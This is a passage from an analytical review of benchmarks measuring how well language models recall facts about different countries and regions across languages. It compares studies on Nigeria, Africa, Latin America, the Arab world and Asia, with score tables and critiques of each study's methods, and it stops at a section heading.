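A model can't make the same guess on XNationQA, the benchmark by Tanwar and colleagues, because the questions name the nation and the answers are years or regions within it. The questions ask when a war began, when a leader was born, and where a national park or UNESCO site is. Each has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. The nations are China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

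Tanwar and colleagues count English, German, Spanish and Russian as Western languages and compare them with Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. GPT-4, the best of the eight models in their main test, did better in the Western languages on every topic. The gap was 5 points on UNESCO sites, 11 on wars, 13 on leaders and 21 on national parks. Mixtral, an open model trained mainly on European languages, scored 82.9% on national parks in the Western languages but 25.3% in the others, which is no better than chance.

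The nations didn't follow the same pattern. The table gives GPT-4's scores averaged over all seven languages, with a simple average of the four topics added:

| Nation | UNESCO sites | Leaders | Wars | National parks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95.8% | 81.0% | 79.5% | 93.3% | 87.4% |
| China | 85.4% | 63.1% | 93.5% | 85.7% | 81.9% |
| United Kingdom | 92.9% | 52.8% | 76.5% | 98.1% | 80.1% |
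| India | 95.9% | 56.1% | 71.4% | 87.3% | 77.7% |
| Japan | 92.1% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 87.8% | 77.0% |
| Spain | 93.2% | 55.5% | 59.3% | 83.0% | 72.8% |
| Germany | 79.7% | 59.0% | 78.3% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| Mexico | 94.0% | 46.2% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 68.4% |
| Russia | 50.3% on leaders and 31.1% on wars pull it down | | | | 62.1% |

Russia's other two scores were much higher, at 93.5% on UNESCO sites and 73.3% on national parks. GPT-4 did better on China, India and Japan than on Germany and Spain, but worse in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese than in German and Spanish. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that a model can contain a good deal of knowledge about a nation without being able to use it in the nation's language.

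The comparison between languages is stronger than the comparison between nations, because the questions are the same in every language but differ for each nation, and some nations' sets may be harder. Russia's wars may be more obscure than China's, for instance. The averages for nations also include a language effect. GPT-4 did unusually badly on German places when asked in Russian, and its scores on German national parks had a standard deviation of 33 points across languages, compared with 3 for British parks. Comparing the nations in English alone would avoid this.

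English scores can also understate what a model knows. Llama-3-8B located 88.5% of the UNESCO sites when prompted in German but only 59.2% in English, and the lower score seems more likely to reflect badly formatted replies than missing knowledge. The models are also old, and none of the nations is in Africa or South America.

### Official statistics about Nigeria

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions as similar as possible across countries. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health, such as its fertility rate in a given year. They wrote them in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and then translated them into English. The team adapted each question to the United Kingdom and the United States and took the answers from those countries' official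 statistics. Eight models each wrote free-form answers to the resulting 1,500 combinations of question, language and country.

The table shows the average scores of the eight models. The last column, calculated from the published averages, gives the score in each language as a share of the English score.

| Prompt language | Nigeria | UK | US | Share of English score kept (Nigeria / UK / US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
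| English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% | |
| Pidgin | 17.5% | 44.9% | 44.2% | 87% / 91% / 88% |
| Hausa | 15.1% | 35.2% | 35.1% | 75% / 72% / 70% |
| Igbo | 13.2% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 66% / 70% / 67% |
| Yoruba | 11.2% | 27.5% | 26.6% | 56% / 56% / 53% |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the UK and US. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered their scores by 9 points on Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on the UK and US. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge effect outweighs the language effect, because the 30-point gap is more than three times the largest language effect on the Nigerian questions.

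That comparison makes the language effect look small, because the models had few correct Nigerian answers to lose. The score drops by 38 points from British questions in English to Nigerian questions in Yoruba. Changing the country first attributes 29 of these points to the country and 9 to the language, while changing the language first attributes 16 to the country and 22 to the language. The averages are about 23 points for the country and 15 for the language. The knowledge effect is still larger, even in the language that lowered the models' scores most, but not three times as large.

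For any given language, the share of questions answered correctly in English that a model also answered correctly in that language was roughly the same whichever country the questions were about. A model's score in that language was therefore close to the share of facts it could recall in English multiplied by this share.

The averages also combine two very different groups of models. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 scored 66% to 79% on the British and American questions in English, but only 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did almost as well on the British and American questions in the Nigerian languages as in English, so language was a minor obstacle for them. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 gave about two-thirds fewer correct answers when those questions were in the Nigerian languages. For the strongest models, missing knowledge accounts for nearly all of the difficulty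 with the Nigerian questions.

### Checking other explanations

A model might recall a figure but fail to express it in Yoruba. To test this, Afolabi and colleagues kept the Nigerian questions in their original languages but asked for answers in English. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yoruba and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell by 0.2 for Igbo and 0.9 for Hausa. Trouble writing answers in these languages therefore explains almost none of the errors.

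Afolabi and colleagues go further and say that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba doesn't know the fact. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the model still had to understand a Yoruba question. The same models scored 9 points higher when the whole question was in English, so they must have known some facts that they couldn't recall when asked in Yoruba. To show that a fact is missing in every language, researchers need to count the questions that a model gets wrong in all five languages. Afolabi and colleagues are releasing the individual answers, which would make this possible.

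The comparison between the US and the UK tests another explanation, that models recall more about a country simply because more people write about it online. The US is much more prominent online than the UK, but the models' scores for the two differed by no more than about a point in any language. Afolabi and colleagues infer that prominence can't explain Nigeria's 30-point deficit, which seems too strong. The result suggests that extra prominence stops helping once a country is as well covered as the UK, but Nigeria may be well below that level.

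The models also did not favour the country where their developers are based. Of the three American models, two scored higher on the US than on the UK, by 1 and 7 points, and the other scored 8 points lower.

Training a model on Nigerian languages didn't seem to supply the facts either. N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, two models adapted to African languages, averaged 9.2% and 4.5% on the Nigerian questions in the four Nigerian languages. N-ATLaS was trained on about 200,000 examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, but it scored 12% in Hausa and 6% in Igbo. Both models are small, with 8 billion parameters, and Afolabi and colleagues didn't test the Llama 3 model they were built from, so the results don't show whether the adaptation helped.

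### How far to trust the Nigerian scores

The 100 questions cover fewer than 100 independent facts. The answers to 81 of the Nigerian ones come from a single report, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, so a model's score on them would depend largely on whether it had learned that report. The American answers are more spread out, with 42 from the National Center for Health Statistics and 38 from the Census Bureau, although 26 of them share one report.

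Eleven questions are about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR means, and can be answered without recalling a figure. Across all languages, the models got 59.8% of these right, compared with 8.6% of the questions from the 2024 survey. The eleven questions accounted for about two-fifths of all correct answers on Nigeria, so the headline score overstates how well the models recalled Nigerian figures.

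Because the survey is recent, some models may have finished training before its results were widely available. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did no better on questions drawn from the 2006 census, answering 9.2% correctly. But there are only three such questions, too few to settle the matter.

Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own, and no other model or person checked its grades. The answers are mostly numbers, and the grader could see the correct ones, so there was little room for favouritism. It also gave GPT-5.6 a higher average than it gave itself in the Nigerian languages. A more serious possibility is that it graded more strictly in some languages than in others, which would look like a language effect.

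Small differences for a single model mean little with so few questions. GPT-5.6 scored 28% on Nigeria in English and 31% in Igbo, but the 95% Wilson interval for the English score runs from about 20% to 37%. The real uncertainty is even larger because the facts are clustered.

### The same test across Africa

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, Afolabi and colleagues built English question sets for all 54 African countries, with 118 to 125 questions on each, and gave them to Claude Opus 5. The 6,689 questions covered three kinds of fact:

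| Kind of fact | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

The model answered 40.1% of questions correctly overall. Accuracy by country ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of questions, four-fifths of which are about statistics. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the same model would have averaged about 73%.

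The high scores on culture and politics come from about a dozen questions of each kind per country, and those questions cover well-known facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. The scores don't show that Claude Opus 5 would do as well on more obscure facts, such as a Chadian singer's birthplace or a dish from one part of Mali.

The low score on statistics partly reflects how strict the questions are. Official sources sometimes disagree, for example on fertility rates, so Afolabi and colleagues chose one source for each indicator. A model that gave another source's figure could be marked wrong. Figures are also hard for models to recall in general. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, a test about US counties, where accuracy was 56.8% on narrative questions and below 15.5% on numerical ones.

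The extension has no British or American set built the same way, so it can't show how much of the low statistics score is specific to Africa. The original comparison of Nigeria with the UK and US is better evidence of a geographic gap, because all three sets consist mostly of statistics.

### Everyday culture and official figures

In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about African languages, finding that language was the main obstacle. Native speakers wrote about 7,500 questions on everyday culture, each with a photograph, in 15 African languages and English. As controls, the team also ran AfriXNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, and AfriMMLU, which consists of general exam questions.

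When the questions changed from English to an African language, five models lost 13 to 47 points on AfriXNLI and 11 to 38 on AfriMMLU, but only 2 to 20 on the multiple-choice cultural questions. Tonja and colleagues treat the larger losses as a gap in language understanding and the smaller ones as a gap in cultural knowledge, and conclude that language is the bigger problem.

These figures all measure the effect of language, because in each case the questions stayed the same and only the language changed. They therefore don't support the conclusion. A knowledge gap would show up in the English scores, which are best compared with scores on similar questions about other countries. Afri-MCQA doesn't include such questions.

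Its free-answer results are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.8% in English and 38.4% in the African languages, so language made almost no difference to its average. It was wrong more than 60% of the time in both cases because it lacked the knowledge or misread the photographs. Gemma 3n 4B, a small open model, fell from 23.5% in English to 6.9% in the African languages. As in NaijaFacts, language seriously hindered only the weaker model.

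Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the kind of fact tested. People write about everyday culture online, so models have often learned these facts but can fail to recall them when asked in another language. Models have learned few official statistics, so changing the language reduces their accuracy little.

Suppose a model can recall 80% of a set of cultural facts and 20% of a set of statistics in English, and that in each set it still gets 55% of those facts right in Yoruba. Missing facts lower its Yoruba score on culture by 20 percentage points, and difficulty with the language lowers it by another 36. For statistics, the reductions are 80 and 9 points. Language is the larger problem for culture and missing knowledge is the larger problem for statistics, even though the model's command of Yoruba is the same in both cases.

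This is a sound explanation of how both findings could be true, but models may know less about everyday African culture than the explanation requires. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.8% in English, far below Claude Opus 5's 95.8% on culture across Africa. The two results come from different models and formats, and they also test different facts. A famous landmark is much easier to recall than the use of an object in a family photograph.

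### Is a country's own language the best one to ask in?

In XNationQA, the models generally did better in a Western language, even on questions about India, China or Japan. But Tanwar and colleagues translated the questions from English, which may have favoured English.

For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers of 31 languages wrote questions about topics that were popular in their own Wikipedia edition but little known elsewhere, and human translators put the questions into English. The best three models did better in the original language than in English, by 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Some weaker models did better in English. Part of the local advantage may come from the exact-match scoring, because chat models often broke the required answer format in English. But Llama 3.1 405B, a base model that followed the format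 well, had the largest advantage of the three.

The best language also varies by country. *CUS-QA* (2025) reports that Czech was generally best for questions about Czechia, but English was better for Slovakia and Ukraine. Llama 3 models even answered questions about Slovakia better in Czech than in Slovak.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate general skill in a language from access to local facts. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English. Some questions were about local culture, and others had no link to any culture. Because the two sets differ in difficulty, the researchers estimated the models' ability with a formula from educational testing:

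*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

Here *P* is the chance of a correct answer, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *θ* is the model's ability on that kind of question in that language. On the culture-neutral questions, ability averaged 0.79 lower in the local language, which would reduce a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 40%. On the local questions, ability was higher in Chinese and French than in English, by 0.48 and 0.42, but in most other languages it was the same as in English or lower.

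Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the difference on neutral questions from the difference on local ones. For Chinese, these were −0.44 and +0.48, so the local language had an advantage of 0.92 after allowing for weaker general skill. The result was positive in 98% of combinations of model and language. They conclude that local languages give better access to local knowledge, but weak language skills often hide this.

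Translation may account for some of that advantage. The neutral questions came from a test written in English, while the local questions were written in the local languages and translated into English by a model. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on the neutral set and the English score on the local set, and both effects inflate the advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations, which should reduce the problem but can't rule it out.

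The results for newer models are easier to interpret. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most of the local questions better in the local language, even before any correction. INCLUDE-2.0 also has paired English and local-language questions for such comparisons.

A local language can also change which answer a model prefers. *Same question, different history* (2026) asked models about disputed credit for inventions and discoveries. The models named the Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov in 85% of answers in Russian, but in only about half of answers in other languages. When the expected answer is local, a preference like this raises the score in the local language even if the model has no extra knowledge.

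The best language for asking about a country depends on the model and on how much text the local language has online. English is usually safer for weaker models and for languages with little text online. For strong models and widely written languages, the local language is often a few points better on local topics. Neither choice helps much with facts that a model never learned, such as most of the Nigerian statistics.

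Researchers measuring a recall gap should therefore ask each question in both languages. In MultiLoKo, even the best models gave correct answers in both languages for fewer than half of the questions they got right in at least one. A test in only one language would have counted many facts as missing that the model could recall in the other. Accepting a correct answer in either language avoids this, but it gives the model two chances to guess, so researchers have to apply the same rule to both country sets.

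## How large the gaps are in current models

The BERT scores on DLAMA-v1 are a poor guide to the models people use now. Researchers have since tested newer models with national statistics, exam questions, news events and questions written from Wikipedia articles. Where they compared regions, they nearly always found a recall gap. The best model in one test scored only 2 percentage points higher on questions about Spain than on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. In another test, the United States was 41 points ahead of countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Part of this variation comes from differences in the questions, so gaps from different tests aren't directly comparable.

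### The gap in 2023

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and several versions of Llama 2, on the same 11 questions about almost every country. The correct answers were World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity. Each statistic covered about 202 countries on average, which made 2,225 questions per model. The prompt included an example about Switzerland and an instruction to reply only with a number.

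Models seldom give such figures exactly, so Moayeri and colleagues measured how far off they were:

relative error = |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the World Bank's figure, averaged over the previous three years. If a country has 10 million people and the model answers 8 million, the error is 0.2. An answer ten times too high gives an error of 0.9. An exact answer gives 0, and the error can't exceed 1.

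| Country group | Mean relative error, 20 models |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High-income countries | 0.346 |
| Low-income countries | 0.480 |

The error for sub-Saharan Africa was about 1.5 times the error for North America. The World Bank counts only the United States, Canada and Bermuda as North America, but the error was almost as low for Europe and Central Asia, which includes many more countries. Of the 15 countries with the lowest errors, 13 were European. The 15 with the highest errors were all low-income countries, and some of their errors were nearly three times as large.

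Every model had a difference of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, and for three-quarters of the models the worst region was sub-Saharan Africa. The most accurate model had a mean error of 0.19, while most were near 0.4.

The error formula may exaggerate the gap for some statistics. If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. If a rich country emits 15 tonnes and the model answers 15.1, the error is less than 0.01, even though the answer is off by the same amount. Carbon dioxide emissions were among the statistics with the widest gaps. Access to electricity has a different problem. Nearly everyone in rich countries has it, so a model that always answered "100%" would make almost no errors on rich countries and large ones on poor countries, even though it had learned nothing about any of them.

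Moayeri and colleagues left out the roughly 11% of cases in which the software couldn't extract a number from the reply, often because the model hadn't given one. If models declined more often when asked about obscure countries, leaving these cases out would also make the gap look smaller than it is.

One of the 20 models, a version of Cohere's Command, could search the web, so its scores don't measure factual recall. Searching reduced its mean error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the difference between its best and worst income groups from 0.15 to 0.02, which shows how much of both came from missing information.

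### Widely documented facts and local ones

Moayeri and colleagues asked only for figures that an international organisation publishes in English. A model could do well on these and still recall little of what people in a country learn at school or need for their work. INCLUDE-2.0, by Romanou and colleagues, tests this kind of knowledge with exam questions instead of facts from a knowledge base. It has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries in 91 languages. Most come from school and university exams, or from tests for professional certificates and licences, such as driving licences.

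Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Romanou and colleagues divide the questions into four kinds:

| Kind | How the answer relates to a place | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | It is the same everywhere | Mathematics, physical laws |
| Region-conditional | It changes from country to country | Speed limits, voting ages, court procedure |
| Region-anchored | It is a fixed fact about a place, and English reference works usually cover it | Major wars, heads of state |
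| Region-embedded | It is a fixed fact about a place, but mostly found in local or specialist sources | Traditional instruments, regional dishes, little-known historical figures |

The last two kinds come closest to factual recall as DLAMA-v1 measures it. In plainer terms, they are widely documented facts and local facts. These are the scores of some of the models when asked in the original language of each question:

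| Model | Same everywhere | Varies by country | Widely documented | Local | Drop from documented to local (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.4% | 62.5% | 16.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 23.0 |
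| Qwen 3.5 27B | 64.0% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 43.0% | 23.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.4% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 32.4% | 7.2 |

The first four are commercial models, which Romanou and colleagues call frontier models. On average, they scored 14.5 points lower on local facts than on widely documented ones. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average drop of 14.4 points, but their results varied widely. Mistral 7B dropped only 7.2 points because its score on widely documented facts was already so low that it could not fall much further. Drops of more than 20 points were common among the better open models.

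Newer models exist, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but their results on Nigerian statistics show that they can still have large gaps.

The drop matters because a test of only capitals, presidents and famous wars will overestimate what a model knows about a place. The drop is not a gap between countries, since both kinds of fact come from the same countries. INCLUDE-2.0 overlaps very little with older tests because its largest subject areas are language and history, and only 133 of its questions are about geography.

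This comparison is partly circular, because GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by whether English reference works were likely to cover each fact. Facts it rated as obscure in English went into the local group, where low scores are to be expected. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that an independent measure of availability would be better. They checked 100 of the labels against the judgement of two people. GPT-5.5's labels matched each person's about 80% of the time on average, while the two people agreed with each other on 76 of the 100 questions. The distinction is therefore usable but imprecise. The local questions may also come from harder exams.

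### Questions that most models miss

A low average score could mean that different models miss different questions. To find facts that models in general seem to lack, Romanou and colleagues pooled the answers of 23 models. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group did no better than chance on it, both in the original language and in English. Of the questions on widely documented or local facts, 13.6% were dark. The share was much higher in a few countries, as these examples with at least 2,000 questions each show:

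| Country | Questions | Dark | Clearly below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% | 16.6% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% | 15.9% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% | 16.1% |
| Paraguay | 2,897 | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% | 8.7% |

Qatar, Israel and Hungary also had shares above 30%, but each had fewer than 260 questions.

A question can count as dark even if some models answer it correctly. If all four frontier models got it right and the other 19 got it wrong, the group would score 17%, which is below chance. Most of the 23 models are open and many are small, so the table is weak evidence about which facts the strongest models fail to recall.

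The last column points to a different problem. A model that guesses at random should be right a quarter of the time. When a group of models does clearly worse than that, something is leading them to the same wrong option. The cause could be a common misconception, a bad translation, or a mistake in the exam's answer key. About half of the dark questions for Ghana and Nigeria are of this kind, as are nearly two-thirds of those for Ethiopia.

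Translation errors are a particular concern for the African countries. The Ghanaian questions are in six languages, including Twi, Ga and Ewe, and the Nigerian ones are in 13. GPT-5.5 translated them all into English, and people didn't check the full set. If it mistranslated a question in Ga, the English version may have no correct answer. Models would then fail in both languages, and the failure would look like a gap in their knowledge.

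Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores in single languages raise similar doubts. It scored 94.3% in Turkish, 92.2% in Gujarati and 90.5% in Nepali, but 45.1% in Ewe and 23.3% in Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia. On 350 questions in Galician, it scored 31.7%. Galician is very close to Portuguese and has millions of speakers in Spain, so a poor grasp of the language is unlikely to explain such a low score. Faulty questions or answers seem at least as likely.

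Romanou and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to compare countries or languages, because each country's questions come from different exams on different subjects. The clusters in Ghana and Nigeria are good places to look for missing knowledge, but they don't show that factual recall is 20 points lower for Ghana than for the average country.

### When the local language helps

On questions tied to a region, all four frontier models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English. Of the 20 open models compared, 18 scored higher in English, by up to 11 points. The exceptions, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B, are among the stronger open models.

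The difference between frontier and open models is consistent across languages. Romanou and colleagues could test 355 combinations of frontier model and language for statistical significance. The original language had a clear advantage in 208 of these and English in 2. Among the 1,800 combinations for open models, English had a clear advantage in 674 and the original language in 181.

Breaking the results down by question type helps explain them. The differences below are calculated from the published scores, and a positive number means the model did better in the original language.

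| Model | Same everywhere | Widely documented | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.2 | +2.1 | +6.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −4.8 | −6.4 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −16.3 | −19.2 | −5.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.3 points lower on questions about subjects like mathematics and physics when they were in the original language. Those questions need no regional knowledge, so the model's main problem is the language. The frontier models handle most of the languages well enough to avoid that loss.

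Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, did 5.6 points worse in English on the same kind of question. The model is unlikely to be better at physics in Nepali or Turkish than in English, so the translated questions were probably a little harder or less clear. That would also explain some of the model's advantage on regional facts.

General translation quality doesn't seem to fully explain the gap on local facts. Subtracting the difference on questions with the same answer everywhere, as Zhang and colleagues did with culture-neutral questions, still leaves an advantage of 5 to 8 points for the original language in all four frontier models. For widely documented facts, the same subtraction leaves about a point or less. The models may have learned local facts from text in the local language and recall them more easily in that language. But local facts also often include names for dishes, instruments and customs,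 which are easy to mistranslate. Romanou and colleagues leave the cause open and mention training data, prompts and the way models split words into tokens as other possibilities.

The test language affects the size of the recall gap. The frontier models scored 14.5 points lower on local facts than on widely documented ones when tested in the original languages, and 20.9 points lower in English. Testing only in English would therefore produce a gap about 44% larger.

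Using a particular language can also raise scores for one place but not for another. On average across 22 models, scores were 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions from mainland China, but 1.2 points lower on questions from Hong Kong. The models scored about the same in Arabic as in English on questions from Egypt, but 3.5 points lower in Arabic on questions from the United Arab Emirates.

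### News events in 22 countries

*TiEBe* compares countries more directly, because it uses one procedure for all of them. Its questions are about notable events from 2015 to April 2025, taken from Wikipedia pages that list each country's events by year. DeepSeek-V3 generated the questions from the news reports cited for each event, wording them to make sense without the reports. The 17,370 English questions cover 22 countries and a "World" category. DeepSeek-V3 also translated the questions for the 16 non-English-speaking countries.

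The nine models included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Accuracy was at least 20 points lower for 12 of the other 21 countries than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Part of the gap comes from timing. Most of the models had finished training in 2023, so they couldn't have learned about many later events. About 78% of the Congolese questions concern 2023 to 2025, compared with 31% of the American ones. When only events from before 2023 were counted, nine countries still trailed the United States by at least 20 points, and the largest gap was 40. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves just 31 English questions about the Congo and 34 about Papua New Guinea, so a single answer changes the Congo's score by more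 than 3 percentage points. The results are convincing evidence that many countries trail the United States by a wide margin, but the exact figures for countries with so few questions are unreliable.

GPT-4.1 had the highest overall accuracy, 14 points ahead of GPT-4o, but its lead was only 2 points on events before 2023. Most of its advantage therefore came from more recent training data. Its accuracy still differed greatly between countries. In *TiEBe*, accuracy also rises with national income.

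For 10 of the 16 countries, translating the questions changed accuracy by less than 3 points on average. The large exceptions were Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea), in which all nine models did much worse. Qwen2 72B also lost a lot of accuracy in other languages, mainly because it refused to answer more often.

A second model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each answer was correct, which adds some error. It agreed with a human grader on 88.5% of 200 answers and was usually stricter when they disagreed. This error is too small to produce a 40-point gap unless DeepSeek-V3 was much stricter about some countries than others.

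### Conflicting results for Latin America

One of the questions about Latin America that Karmim and colleagues generated from Wikipedia articles asks in which Mexican state the *memela*, a corn dish, is traditional. Another asks on which day of the month people in Argentina and neighbouring countries eat gnocchi (the 29th). They made a similar set for Spain, which allows a comparison within one language. These are the scores in Spanish:

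| Model | Spanish-speaking Latin America | Spain | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 85.4% | 87.6% | 2.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 83.9% | 87.1% | 3.2 |
| PatagonIA | 82.0% | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Mistral Small | 78.5% | 84.3% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5% | 88.0% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2% | 76.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 | 75.8% | 83.7% | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.6% | 81.0% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.8% | 79.1% | 10.3 |

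Every model did better on Spain than on Latin America, by an average of 6.3 points. The gap was smaller for the larger Mistral models. They may have learned more about Latin America, but their scores on Spain were also already high and had less room to rise. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, had a gap close to the average.

The questions about Latin America could be harder than those about Spain for reasons unrelated to region. Karmim and colleagues followed Wikipedia's categories down five levels for the Latin American countries but only three for Spain, because Spain had so many more articles. Articles deeper in the category tree tend to be less relevant to a country's culture and may be more obscure.

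All nine models did better in Spanish than in English on Spanish-speaking Latin America, but three did slightly better in English than in Portuguese on Brazil. Llama 3.1 8B also did better in English on Spain, scoring 80.5% compared with 76.0% in Spanish. The results are therefore less uniform than Karmim and colleagues suggest when they write that all the models did better in Spanish or Portuguese than in English.

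*ListQA* seems to contradict the idea that models have weaker factual recall for Latin America, since South America is among its best-scoring regions and Africa among its worst. Its questions require lists of 3 to 10 items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. The F1 score combines the share of a model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items it includes. GPT-5.4 scored 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0% without extended reasoning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7% with it. Most of the difficulty came from recall, since giving Claude Opus 4.6 the right Wikipedia page raised its score from 34.6% to 84.7%.

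The two results conflict less than they seem to. Of about 180 South American questions, 120 are about Brazil, six about Argentina and three about Bolivia. The annotators picked popular subjects from English Wikipedia tables, so the South American questions may simply be about famous subjects. Karmim and colleagues used Spanish and Portuguese Wikipedia articles about local culture and compared Latin America with Spain, not with Africa and Asia. A model could easily do well on Brazilian football or film awards and still know less about Bolivian customs than about Spanish ones.

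The African result has a similar limit, because 240 of about 285 questions concern Egypt or South Africa and only three concern Nigeria. All the questions are also in English, so *ListQA* can't distinguish a lack of knowledge about a region from a lack of English text about it.

### The Arab world and Asia

The best recent evidence in Arabic, *AraDynFact* (Iacobacci, Altam and colleagues, 2026), reports scores but does not measure a gap. The study used about 60,000 articles from the "Middle East" category of Arabic Wikipedia. A large version of Qwen3 split the articles into single facts, rewrote each fact to make sense on its own, and turned the facts into questions. *AraDynFact* tested 17 open-weight models on 13,064 of these questions, and the same Qwen3 model graded the answers.

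Most scores were between 20% and 45%. On the largest group, 4,263 simple factual questions, the results were:

| Model | Type | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 40% |
| Command R7B Arabic | Arabic | 35% |
| Fanar 9B | Arabic | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | General | 30% |
| SILMA 9B | Arabic | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 20% |

Arabic models other than SILMA did better than general models of similar size, but the largest general models did best. As with arBERT on DLAMA-v1, training on Arabic seems to help with Arab facts. The results don't show whether the Arabic models are still less accurate about the Middle East than about the West, because no questions covered another region. The method can work with other sources, so researchers could test this by running it on articles about Western Europe.

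In the study by Iacobacci and colleagues, questions labelled difficult weren't much harder for the models than those labelled easy. On questions about causes, gpt-oss-120b answered 45% correctly at the lowest difficulty level and 44% at the highest. Success may depend mainly on whether a model has learned the underlying facts. The labels, which the question-writing model assigned, may also be unreliable. All 17 models are open, and none is as strong as the best commercial models of late 2026.

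Whether models do worse on Asia than on other regions depends on the test. In ListQA, Asia ranked near the bottom with Africa. Moayeri and colleagues found that East Asia and the Pacific often had some of the highest errors, but that region includes many small island states as well as China and Japan. In XNationQA, GPT-4 did better on China, India and Japan than on Germany and Spain.

### The results by region

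| Region | Questions | Models | Size of the gap | Conflicting or weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | World Bank statistics (Moayeri and colleagues) | 20 models of 2023 | Mean error about 1.5 times North America's | The formula may exaggerate errors on small figures |
| DR Congo and similar countries | News events (*TiEBe*) | Nine, including GPT-4.1 | Up to 41 points below the United States | Few questions from before 2023 |
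| Nigeria | Official statistics (Afolabi and colleagues) | Eight, including Claude Opus 5 | About 30 points below the UK and US in English | Claude Opus 5 scored over 95% on politics and on culture across Africa |
| Ghana and Nigeria | Exam questions (Romanou and colleagues) | 23, mostly open | 30% to 34% of regional questions at or below chance, against 13.6% overall | Exams differ by country, and translations may contain errors |
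| Spanish-speaking Latin America | Local culture (Karmim and colleagues) | Nine, including Mistral Large | 2 to 10 points below Spain | South America is among the best regions in *ListQA* |
| Middle East | Arabic Wikipedia (Iacobacci and colleagues) | 17 open models | Mostly 20% to 45% correct, with no other region for comparison | No commercial models |
| Asia | Lists from Wikipedia tables (*ListQA*) | 34, including GPT-5.4 | Among the lowest scores, with Africa | GPT-4 did better on China, India and Japan than on Germany and Spain in XNationQA |

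## Why recall differs between countries, and what narrows the gap

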